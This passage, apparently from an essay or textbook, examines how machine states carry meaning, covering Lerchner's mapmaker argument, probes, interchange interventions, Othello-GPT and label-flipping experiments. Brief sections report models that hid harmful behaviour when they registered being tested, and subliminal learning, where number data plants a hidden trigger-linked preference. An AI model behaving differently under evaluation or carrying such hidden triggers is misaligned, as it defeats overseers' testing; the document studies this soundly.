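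Worden chooses the first option and suggests that there is an analogue model of space somewhere in the brain. Neighbouring points in the model correspond to neighbouring points in the world, as on a paper map or in the image from a lens, so it needs little or no decoding. He mentions Bose–Einstein condensates, a rare state of matter found in superfluids, as one possible physical basis. He presents this as an idea to investigate, and says that his negative conclusion doesn't depend on it.

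I don't think resemblance removes the need for a user. If we glued an accurate floor plan inside the robot's casing, the robot would still bump into chairs, because nothing would connect the plan to its steering. If something did connect them, the explanation would be the same kind we gave for the digital map. It seems more likely that the third step is wrong, and that a code can be about something definite because of what it is connected to, even with no manual for decoding it.

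Searle also denied that connecting a machine to the world would give its symbols meaning. In the "robot reply" to his 1980 paper, critics proposed putting the program into a robot with a camera and limbs. He answered that the camera would only supply more symbols, which the program would shuffle by rules as before. Bishop and Nasuto agree, and they give an example that challenges the view that living tissue would help. Nasuto and colleagues built a mobile robot controlled by rat neurons grown on an array of electrodes. The living neurons received signals from the robot's surroundings, but Bishop and Nasuto report no evidence that the system understood anything. They think it lacked a metabolism of its own, so nothing was at stake for it.

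The rat-neuron robot is weak evidence, since it is unclear what would have counted as a sign of understanding in so simple a system. But it does help separate the question of whether anything matters to the robot from the question of whether its signals carry information about a wall ahead. The signals could carry that information even if nothing matters to the robot.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

In March 2026, Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published *The Abstraction Fallacy*, the most discussed recent version of the outside-reader view. Lerchner (2026) argues that computation is a description of physical events, and that a description needs somebody to make it, whom he calls the *mapmaker*. He states that the view does not represent his employer's position, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

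He distinguishes two things that engineers often treat as one. *Discretization* is physical, as when a transistor settles at 5 volts and stays there despite small disturbances. *Alphabetization* is the assignment of such states to a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1, and only a mapmaker can do it. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical change, but it makes no difference to the computation because the mapmaker has decided to treat both voltages as the same symbol.

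The mapmaker's concepts, Lerchner says, must come from experience. A person forms the concept of red by extracting what many experiences of red have in common. An algorithm can group similar images, but without any experience of red to anchor it, the group is only a dense region in a space of numbers. This leads him to put consciousness before computation:

physics → consciousness → concepts → computation.

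He thinks people who expect a sufficiently complex program to become conscious have reversed this order, because they expect the program to produce the interpreter who must first give its states meaning.

Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. With one key the series is a melody, with another it is the same melody backwards, and with a third it is a stream of share prices. He infers that the voltages do not determine which computation is taking place.

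Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that he has described a single series of states, and that many readings always fit one of those. A mechanism also has a structure of possible responses, which we can discover by changing one of its states and watching what follows. They distinguish three kinds of choice that people make when they describe a system:

- *Labels*, such as calling a voltage "1" or "red". These are arbitrary.
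- *Boundaries, variables and interventions*, meaning what counts as the system, how we divide up its states and which changes we consider. These depend on theory, but experiments can show that a choice was a bad one.
- *Grain*, or how finely to group the states. Once we have made the other choices and settled on a measure, the system's own responses to change determine this.

Suppose the camera module in a car sends a number from 0 to 255, and the brakes come on for anything above 127. An engineer who sorts the numbers into odd and even will wrongly expect a change from 200 to 201 to affect the brakes. If she divides them at 127, she can predict that a change from 100 to 200 will stop the car. Her predictions will be just as good whether she calls the two groups "green" and "red" or gives them meaningless names. Whether a grouping predicts the braking therefore depends on how the car works,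 even though she chooses the names.

Engineers likewise designed the circuit to respond the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts, but once it is built, the next transistor does so without their help. Lerchner replies that identifying any physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state" already involves alphabetization. Bishop and Nasuto add that even a well-chosen grouping belongs to our description of the mechanism and does not make the mechanism itself computational. This dispute is partly about the word "computation". Ma and Kanai acknowledge that another name for their view may suit readers who reserve the word for symbols that somebody interprets. The division at 127 affects when the car brakes, whichever name we use.

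Lerchner also argues that content has no causal effect in a machine. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts, and it would switch the same way if its symbols referred to nothing. This describes the gate correctly, but a channel in a nerve cell also opens when a voltage crosses a threshold, and we don't usually conclude that pain has no effect on what people do. Lerchner replies that experience in a living creature is itself a physical state, so it can have physical effects. A defender of machine consciousness could say the same about a machine's states. To rule that out, Lerchner needs his claim that experience depends on a particular physical constitution, which the melody example doesn't establish.

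Lerchner concedes that a robot with sensors and actuators solves the "referential aspect" of the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols connect with things in the world. His *transduction fallacy* is the assumption that such a robot must therefore experience something. So even on his view, the cleaning robot's map can refer to the chair, though he denies that it means anything to the robot as an experiencing subject.

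### Meaning for the system itself

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness meant to work without an outside reader. According to Mindt, it holds that the properties of an experience are identical to the properties of a system's cause–effect structure, which is roughly how the system's parts affect one another. Φ (phi) measures how far this structure exceeds what the parts would have separately. In IIT, information is intrinsic if the system has it regardless of any sender or receiver.

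Mindt sees integrated information theory (IIT) as a third step after Shannon's theory and Kolchinsky and Wolpert's survival-based definition, because IIT concerns what the information is like from the system's own point of view.

Worden objects that Φ depends on an outsider's interpretation of physical events as a computation, so it cannot be intrinsic to a brain. IIT's supporters, who reject the view that computation suffices for consciousness, can answer much as Ma and Kanai do. The theory's rule selects the grain at which the integrated cause–effect structure is greatest, so an observer cannot simply choose one. Ma and Kanai admit that different measures of this kind may select different grains in the same system, and that choosing a measure depends on a theory of consciousness. This leaves some room for disagreement, though much less than in the case of the melody.

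Even if IIT is right, "meaning" in the theory is different from what our engineer wants to know. Mindt explains that IIT does not aim to characterise the information a system receives from the world or sends to it. Cars B and E have the same internal structure, so they would have the same intrinsic information, although one has a fault and the other learned a foreign code. The simple two-part car has no feedback from planner to camera, and IIT assigns zero Φ to any system whose signals run only one way. The theory therefore implies that this car has no experience, which leaves open whether its 1 stands for a red lamp.

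### Doing without content

One could avoid the question of who reads a machine's state by dropping the idea of content. Freestone leans this way when he tells engineers that semantics is human convention, which leaves no separate meaning to look for in a robot's data. Philosophers call this position *eliminativism* because it removes content from our account of the world instead of explaining it.

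Cappelen and Dever's sceptic, Alfred, treats the outputs of AI systems as causal prods. On his view, Lucie's SmartCredit score merely causes a loan officer to refuse her mortgage, much as an alarm clock gets people out of bed. Nobody needs a theory of what the alarm's ringing refers to.

This works surprisingly well for the cars. We can describe Car B completely by writing "1 when the lamp is red; drives on when it receives 1", and a pedestrian needs nothing more. If a mechanic asks which module to repair, we can give her the engineers' plan, which is a fact about people.

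This account works less well for Lucie. The loan officer refuses her because he takes the digits as a reason to think that she won't repay, not because they affect him directly, as a loud noise would. An eliminativist can allow for this by saying that the output is only evidence. Tree rings are evidence of a tree's age without being a statement about it. Similarly, a detector's output could be evidence that a stop sign is ahead, because the output usually occurs when there is one.

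Cappelen and Dever ask what exactly the network's output is evidence of. The network responds to some property of images, which we can call S. Nearly all the training images with S were images of stop signs. Adversarial images are pictures that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network classifies them wrongly. They show that S, whatever it is, is not the property of showing a stop sign, because an image can have either property without the other. The output is therefore excellent evidence of S, which nobody can describe, and less reliable evidence of the stop signs that people care about.

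A defender of the evidence-only view can answer that users need only the probabilities. Suppose that a detector responds to 99% of scenes with a stop sign and to 1% of scenes without one. If one scene in ten contains a stop sign, the chance that there is one when the detector responds is

(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 92%.

On a motorway where only one scene in a thousand contains a stop sign, it falls to

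(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%.

These figures are useful to a driver, and we can calculate them without deciding what the output means. They also show that evidence differs from content. If the output means "stop sign", it presumably means this on the motorway too, where it is usually false. On the evidence-only view, the output is weaker evidence there, and no single response is false. To call a response a mistake, we need a standard, which could come from the detector's training, its designers or the people who rely on it.

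Someone could accept that standard as a fact about people and still deny that anything in the machine has content. I don't think property S refutes this position, but it does show that the position is less simple than it looks, because the probabilities hold only for scenes like those used to measure them. To predict how the detector will respond to an altered sign or a new kind of sign, we need to know more about S. People who believe the output has content need to know this too, because calling S the content doesn't explain what S is.

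### A variable called "pain"

Lerchner says that building highly capable AI does not in itself create a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake, since no program is conscious merely because of what it computes. He hopes this will free AI safety from what he calls the welfare trap. Like Bishop and Nasuto, he doesn't restrict consciousness to living things. He thinks an artificial system with the right physical constitution might be conscious, but not because of its program.

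Ma and Kanai leave the question more open. Their criteria exclude properties that depend only on labels, but meeting these criteria would not show that a system is conscious. They also think that a lack of biological tissue doesn't settle whether it is. A chatbot's reports about its feelings are not enough evidence on their own, and they recommend asking whether such reports are connected to the relevant kind of internal organisation. In a standard transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, internal activity is short-lived, and anything that lasts is usually in the stored text, an external memory or the weights. Ma and Kanai conclude that, from one session to the next, such a system lacks the organisation they require, however complex its activity is while it produces a word.

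A programmer can name a variable "pain" and raise it by one whenever a robot bumps into a chair. If she renames it G0034, as McDermott would advise, the robot will behave as before and feel whatever it felt before, if anything. The name is therefore no evidence that the robot feels pain. The lack of such a name is not evidence against pain either, because nobody names most of the states in a trained network, whether or not any of them is painful.

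## What a neural network carries and what it uses

Nobody documents what the internal states of a trained network stand for, so researchers have to work it out after training. They usually start by looking for a pattern of numbers that correlates with something in the input. An engineer working on a self-driving car might photograph a thousand junctions, record the numbers that the camera module passes to the planner for each photograph, and look for a rule that recovers the colour of the traffic light from those numbers. If she finds one, the numbers carry information about the light, but she doesn't yet know whether the planner uses it.

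### Training a probe

Her rule would be a *probe*, a small model trained to read a property off a network's internal activations. She can train one in four steps.

1. Run the network on many inputs and save the activations at one place inside it.
2. Label each set of activations with the property, here red or green.
3. Use most of these pairs to train a classifier that takes the activations and gives a probability for each label. The network's own weights stay as they were.
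4. Test the classifier on the remaining pairs.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label. A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains that a good test score sets a minimum on how much information the activations carry. If half the lamps are red, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the colour of the next one. If the probe gives the right colour a probability of 0.9 on every test photograph, its average loss is −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits. The activations therefore carry at least 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 bits about the lamp's colour, and another probe might recover more.

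The score reveals much less about the car. A probe can read the lamp perfectly in the ordinary car, in Car B and in Car C, because it learns whichever code the camera module uses. The word "red" comes from the engineer's labels. The camera module might also pass on a second number that records the colour, which the planner multiplies by zero. A probe would read red from this number too, although changing the number would never affect the brakes. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point that a system's states can carry a great deal of information about something even if none of those states has a role that depends on what the state is about.

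As in Skyrms's signalling games, the amount of information an internal state carries doesn't reveal errors. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on how different sciences use the word "representation", gives the example of someone wearing prisms over their eyes. At first this person may reach left for an object on the right, although their internal states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

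### Harding's three conditions

Jacqueline Harding, a philosopher at Stanford University, proposes three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property and gives a test for each.

- *Information.* The activations carry information about the property. The test is to train a successful probe.
- *Use.* The system uses this information to perform its task. To test this, researchers change the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, while what probes read about other properties stays roughly the same. The output should get worse in a way that fits the property.
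- *Misrepresentation.* It must be possible for the activations to be wrong about the property. Here researchers take a case in which the system failed and change the activations so that probes read the true value. If the output improves as expected, the original activations misrepresented the property.

In one example, Harding asks us to imagine that BERT, an early language model, has wrongly classified "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treated "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we would change the activations until the probes classified "waltzes" as a noun, then check whether BERT now rated the sentence as more likely to be grammatical.

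Requiring the output to change in a fitting way rules out some misleading results. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" by giving "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular, the two should become about equally likely. If the model switched to "was" instead, its answer might be worse, but this wouldn't show that it had been using that information.

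These tests give sensible results for most of our cars. If mud on the lens makes the ordinary car's state 0 at a red lamp, setting the state to 1 stops the car, so the state had misrepresented the lamp. Car A's state is 0 at every lamp, so it carries no information and, by the first condition, doesn't represent the colour.

Car B is a harder case. At a red lamp, the probe already reads red, so there is nothing to correct, which fits the engineers' view that the fault is in the planner. If we replace the state with a random one, Car B stops at half the red lamps instead of none. Its driving improves, so by the second test the car doesn't use the information for the task of obeying the lamps, even though the state controls every move it makes. Under the rules of Car E's home country, the same change would make its driving worse. Harding accepts that her account depends on the task, which the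 researcher has to specify.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions much like the first two but doesn't tie them to a task, and it drops the third. Harding wants representation to help explain success and misrepresentation to help explain failure, but the later paper objects that neither explains anything on its own. Car B supports this objection, since its state is right and the car still fails. Even so, the correction test is useful for repairs, because it shows that cleaning the lens will help the muddy car but not Car B.

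### Swapping a state between two runs

Erasing information can show that a state matters. To test a more specific claim about what the state means, researchers use an *interchange intervention*, which replaces a state in one run of a network with its value from another run. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, much of which comes from work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues.

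The engineer writes down a simple algorithm that she thinks the car follows, such as "find the colour of the lamp, then stop if it is red". She then tests whether the state p(x) functions as the colour in that algorithm.

1. Run the car on input 1, a green lamp. Its state is 0 and it goes.
2. Run it on input 2, a red lamp, and save the state, which is 1.
3. Run it on input 1 again, but replace the state with the saved 1.
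4. Make the same change in the algorithm, by keeping the green scene but setting the colour to red. The algorithm predicts that the car will stop.
5. Compare the prediction with what the car does, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

The share of correct predictions is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

| Car | Green lamp, state from a red lamp | Red lamp, state from a green lamp | Accuracy |
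|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | stops | goes | |
| Ordinary | stops | goes | 100% |
| C | stops | goes | 100% |
| A | goes | goes | 50% |
| B | goes | stops | 0% |

Car C passes even if the engineer has the wrong manual, because she uses values the car itself produced. Car B fails, but it would pass if her algorithm were "go if the lamp is red". The test therefore separates Car B from the ordinary car, which a probe could not do.

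Transferring a signal from one input to another can also distinguish "the lamp is red" from "stop". Car D's planner combines the lamp state with an emergency flag to produce a brake command. Suppose input 1 has a green lamp with the flag up, and input 2 has a red lamp with the flag down. If the engineer transfers only the brake command from input 2 to input 1, the car stops, but if she transfers only the lamp state, the car still goes because the flag overrides a red lamp.

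Real networks often spread a property over many neurons, so swapping the value of one neuron isn't enough to change it. Suppose two neurons have the values 1 and 3 at a green lamp and 5 and 1 at a red one, and the planner reads the colour from their sum, which is 4 for green and 6 for red. Their difference records something else, such as the distance to the junction. To change only the colour at the green lamp, we set the sum to 6 and keep the difference at −2, which gives the neurons the values 2 and 4. Copying only the first neuron's value from the red lamp would give a sum of 8, which stands for neither colour.

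Taking sums and differences is a simple *alignment map*, a reversible translation from the network's activations into the variables of the proposed algorithm. If swaps in the network and in the algorithm have matching effects, researchers call the algorithm a *causal abstraction* of the network. For large networks, they use training to search for a map that makes the effects match.

### How Othello-GPT codes a board

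The best-known test of these ideas in a trained network involves Othello, a two-player game on a 64-square board. One player has black discs and the other has white. A legal move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves such as "C4" with legal ones. Its vocabulary consisted of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. They did not give it the rules or any description of the board or the discs' colours. After the model had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory of particular games can't explain this, because a version trained without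 any games that began with one of the four possible openings still had an error rate of 0.02%.

To test whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20% on the trained network, compared with 27% to 29% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7% on the trained network but only to about 26% on the random one, which shows that a nonlinear probe of this size could not recover the board state unless training had first organised the information.

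Li and colleagues then changed the activations until the probe read a different colour on one square, and checked whether the network's predictions fitted the new board. They counted an error for each legal move missing from the predictions and for each illegal move among them. Judged against the changed board, the original predictions averaged 2.68 errors, and the predictions after the intervention averaged 0.12. For boards that could never arise in a real game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network was therefore using what the probe had read. They concluded that the network's representation of the board seemed to be essentially nonlinear.

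Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels. They report 75% for the best linear probe with black and white labels, while Li and colleagues' figures imply nearly 80%, but the gap is large either way.

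A little algebra shows why the labels made such a difference. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black when m and t are equal. Suppose that a linear probe could detect this from a score

wm + vt + k

that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases, m = t = 1 and m = t = −1, have scores of w + v + k and −w − v + k. Both would have to be positive, so their sum, 2k, would be positive too. The two white cases have scores of w − v + k and −w + v + k, which also add up to 2k, but would both have to be negative. No weights can satisfy both requirements. A nonlinear probe can combine m and t, so it can recover the colours. Li and colleagues had found real information about the board, but their probe had to translate it from the network's terms into theirs.

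Nanda and colleagues could then change the network's predictions by adding directions to its activations. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction for that square at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without intervention. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

The same added direction makes a disc black when black is to move and white when white is to move, which is what we would expect if it means "mine". Changing one disc on one board doesn't by itself show whether the direction means "mine" or a colour, since turning a black disc white also turns one of black's discs into one of white's. Some of the network's attention heads, which pass information between positions in the list of moves, also attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

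Training probably favoured this code because a legal move traps the opponent's discs between the player's own, whichever colour is playing, so the network can use one rule for both players. The researchers chose black and white because people describe an Othello board that way, but the network was never shown coloured discs. Its code isn't a simple relabelling like Car C's, because "mine" switches from one colour to the other after each move. A similar mismatch could arise in a car if an engineer with a map looked for a state that means "the north–south road has a red light", when the planner only needs a signal for whether the light facing the car is red.

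The board code explains only part of what the network does. Nanda and colleagues expected the network to work out the board first and then the legal moves, but from about the middle of the game, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may work when most squares are full. Changing the board code late in the game still changed the predictions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use more than one method at once.

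Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, which doesn't learn from labelled examples. They also found that the models had learned very similar features of the board. These findings make it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one network.

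### One network, thousands of explanations

The Othello result may suggest that a network has one correct description, which researchers will find if they try enough labels. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. In their first example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

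Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. These algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ, so the neurons between input and output would have different meanings under each.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed. They found 85 perfect ones. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also started with two possible algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network. These counts exclude readings that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, as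 the AND and OR readings of a single gate do.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond four did not clearly reduce it further.

Two facts make part of this variety less worrying. A circuit that can compute XOR on its own isn't necessarily the one the whole network relies on, just as a car that could stop using either of its two cameras may rely on only one. And apart from some added noise, two binary inputs allow only four cases in which competing explanations could disagree. But the 159 matches passed the stricter interchange test. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones,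 so the problem isn't confined to XOR. They acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale should show why.

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether we need a single explanation. If we only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets us do so may be good enough. An engineer who wants to know whether a network will stop a car can use either of two explanations that agree about stopping. She has to choose between them if she plans to change a part of the network they disagree about. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. They suggest using stricter tests that also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out, and checking each explanation by several independent methods.

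### When any algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues found a more serious problem with the alignment map. They proved that if researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated, then they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, under the following assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- no layer loses information about the input;
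- at every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it;
- the network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the steps of the algorithm;
- the network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the second and third assumptions allow a map built with complete information about the network to identify the input from the activations and replace them with activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts. We could do something similar in a car by putting a laptop between the camera module and the planner. If the laptop can identify every scene and stores the planner's response to every code, it can make the car pass any interchange test. Passing would show how much information the laptop contains, but not what the camera module's states mean to the planner.

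The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could train one. They used language models from the Pythia family and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their proposed algorithm first worked out the order of the names and then chose one of them. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights, although these models couldn't do the task. In the largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

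Not every map succeeds in practice. In another task, one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy with every map tested, apparently because even the nonlinear map was too small. But a high interchange score is weak evidence on its own when the map is flexible enough to get the same score from a random network.

### Choosing which maps to allow

If unrestricted maps can support false conclusions as well as true ones, researchers need a reason to allow some maps and exclude others. Sutter and colleagues compare three options, each of which depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

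| Maps allowed | Assumption | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups of neurons for each variable | Individual neurons are the units of the code | Some single neurons respond to a recognisable property | Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties |
| Linear maps | The network stores properties along directions in its activations | They work in Othello-GPT, and fit better as a network learns its task | Some properties seem to have a nonlinear code |
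| Nonlinear maps of limited size | The code may be complicated, but only up to a point | They can find information that linear maps miss | There is no agreed limit |

Researchers debated the same problem for probes, since a large enough probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. One proposal was to compare the probe with a control that measured how much it could memorise. Another was to report the probe's accuracy together with its complexity, so that readers could see how much of the result depended on the probe. Sutter and colleagues note that none of these proposals settled the matter.

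Harding gives a clearer reason for the restriction. She treats a probe as a stand-in for the later part of the network, which has to extract the information from the activations. The probe is a plausible stand-in only if the later part could extract it in a similar way. She proposes that probes be linear and no larger than necessary, but allows that evidence about a particular network could overturn either requirement.

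For a simple planner that just adds up weighted inputs, the best defence of the linear restriction is that if we need a large nonlinear probe to find the lamp's colour in those inputs, the planner can't be getting it from them in the same way. The argument is weaker for an early layer of a large network, because the many layers after it can do complicated decoding. For Othello-GPT, we have evidence beyond this argument. The linear code for "mine" and "yours" predicted the effects of simple changes to the activations, without a powerful map that could have supplied the answer.

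### Naming states with the model's own words

Probes can find only properties that somebody thought to label. On 6 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a method that takes its labels from a language model's own vocabulary instead. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) briefly introduces the work, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it in full in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

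Their *Jacobian lens* labels an internal state with the words the state tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how small changes in one layer's activations would affect the final layer.

1. For a given layer, calculate these rates of change at many places in a text.
2. Average them over a thousand texts to get a single table J. This keeps a state's general tendency to lead to a word and reduces the influence of any one context.
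3. Multiply the activations h by J, then apply the model's usual final step, which turns activations into a probability for each word in its vocabulary.
4. Read off the words with the highest probabilities.

In symbols, with W for the table that turns final activations into word scores,

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales the activations and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

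A probe labels a state by what was in the input, whereas the lens labels it by its effect on the output. Car B shows how sharply these labels can differ. After the memory fault in the small trained car, a positive state makes braking less likely. A probe would label this state "red" because it occurs at red lamps, but a lens of this kind would label it "go".

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to count to five and "introspect deeply". While it counted, the lens gave the words "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer. In models that researchers had trained to misbehave, the lens gave words such as "secretly" and "trick".

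Researchers test the names they give to directions in a network's activations by changing the activations. One method measures how strongly the activations point in the directions for two words, swaps the two amounts, and leaves the rest of the activations alone. Suppose a model is about to name the capital of France, and we swap "France" and "Spain" in this way. If the later layers use these directions as the names suggest, the answer should change from Paris to Madrid. Unlike an ordinary interchange intervention, this method needs no second input.

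Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the states that the lens can name. The model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Removing states with names such as "fake" and "fictional", which seemed to register that the model was being tested, sometimes brought out hidden harmful behaviour. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the states that this training had introduced largely reversed the improvement. This is stronger evidence than a plausible list of words, because the named states affected behaviour that the researchers had not trained directly.

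The names are still approximate. The lens gives mostly uninterpretable results in roughly the first third of the model's layers. It has more word directions than the activations have dimensions, so there is more than one way to break a state down into words. Gurnee and colleagues deal with this by allowing only a few words at a time, but they call the exact limit somewhat arbitrary.

The basic version of the lens also finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, although the paper describes extensions for longer phrases. Othello-GPT's vocabulary, for example, contains 60 squares and no words for "mine" or "yours", so a lens of this kind could describe the state for one of the player's own discs only as a list of the moves that state made more likely.

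## Words that mean one thing to people and another to a language model

Unlike Othello-GPT, whose vocabulary consisted of moves on a board, a chatbot mostly uses ordinary words and parts of words, whose meanings people settled long before anyone trained the network. Each word a language model produces becomes part of its input for the next, so the model is both the producer and a consumer of its words. The people who read them are also consumers. Researchers know what the words mean to people, so they can compare this with what the model does with them.

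### Calling a good review negative

A driver who moves to Car E's home country has to learn that red means go. Researchers have set language models a similar task by swapping the words "positive" and "negative". These experiments rely on *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues gave models from OpenAI and Google 16 examples of each label and then a new item to classify. In the sentiment task, every favourable review in the prompt was labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". The researchers scored the answers by the ordinary labels, so a model that kept to the ordinary meanings would do well, one that guessed would get 50%, and one that followed the examples perfectly would get close to 0%.

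Across six tasks with two labels each, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 chose the originally correct label an average of 90.3% of the time when given ordinary examples and 22.5% when the examples had their labels swapped. It therefore followed the swapped labels about 77.5% of the time. Someone who knew about the swap could have interpreted its answers accordingly and found most of them right.

Smaller models mostly kept to the ordinary sense, and no version of GPT-3 did worse than guessing. Wei and colleagues concluded that models become able to override a word's usual meaning as they grow. Training also mattered. Google's PaLM scored as low as 31%, whereas Flan-PaLM, the same model after extra training on tasks phrased as instructions, never fell clearly below chance. That training used ordinary labels and seems to have made the model rely more on their usual meanings. It didn't make the models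 worse at learning codes in general. With the labels "foo" and "bar", which have no usual sense to overcome, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6%.

Those models are now several generations old. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot flip their labels. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero, but he counts an override only if a prediction matches both the ordinary label and the swapped one. No prediction can match both, so even a model that followed the swap perfectly would score zero.

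His other figures are more informative. On one set of film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B classified 92.5% correctly after eight ordinary examples and 47.4% after eight swapped ones, so it followed the swap in 52.6% of cases. One swapped example had lowered its accuracy on sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points, so adding examples was still increasing the effect when the experiment stopped. His prompt also included an instruction to classify the sentiment of each review, which favours the ordinary sense.

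Two other studies suggest that more examples would have helped. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model adopted flipped labels for financial news, but it needed many more examples to do so than to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 or 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels in some tasks. A word's usual meaning therefore seems to have a strong initial influence that enough examples can outweigh, even in small models.

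All these experiments measure the model's final choice of label. A model that calls a good review "negative" might still represent the review as good and swap the word at the last step, as a person playing a game of opposites would. Researchers could test this with an interchange intervention on the state that seems to record the sentiment.

### Numbers that pass on a taste for wolves

The label "foo" has no ordinary meaning, but anybody can work out what it means from the examples in the prompt. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case, which they called *subliminal learning*. They found that lists of numbers written by one model could pass on that model's favourite animal to another model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as follows.

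1. Tell one model, the teacher, that it loves wolves. This goes in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers. Throw away any reply that contains anything else, and collect 10,000 of the rest.
3. Train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, to produce these replies. It never sees the instruction about wolves.
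4. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on the numbers, this rose to 50.4% at the best setting tried with the model's default system prompt, which begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. When the final questions omitted that prompt, the figure dropped to 12.9%.

The researchers had trained the student with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of adjustments to add to them. In tests with cats and eagles, most of the effect remained when they applied these adjustments only while the model processed the word "Qwen", and very little remained when they applied them everywhere except at that word. People read "Qwen" as the name of a product, but training had also made it a trigger for talking about a particular animal, which no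 one would guess from reading the prompt.

Nief and colleagues think the whole effect is a by-product of LoRA, since it disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. They also tested whether the teacher and student must be copies of the same model, as Cloud and colleagues' results had suggested. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

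| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
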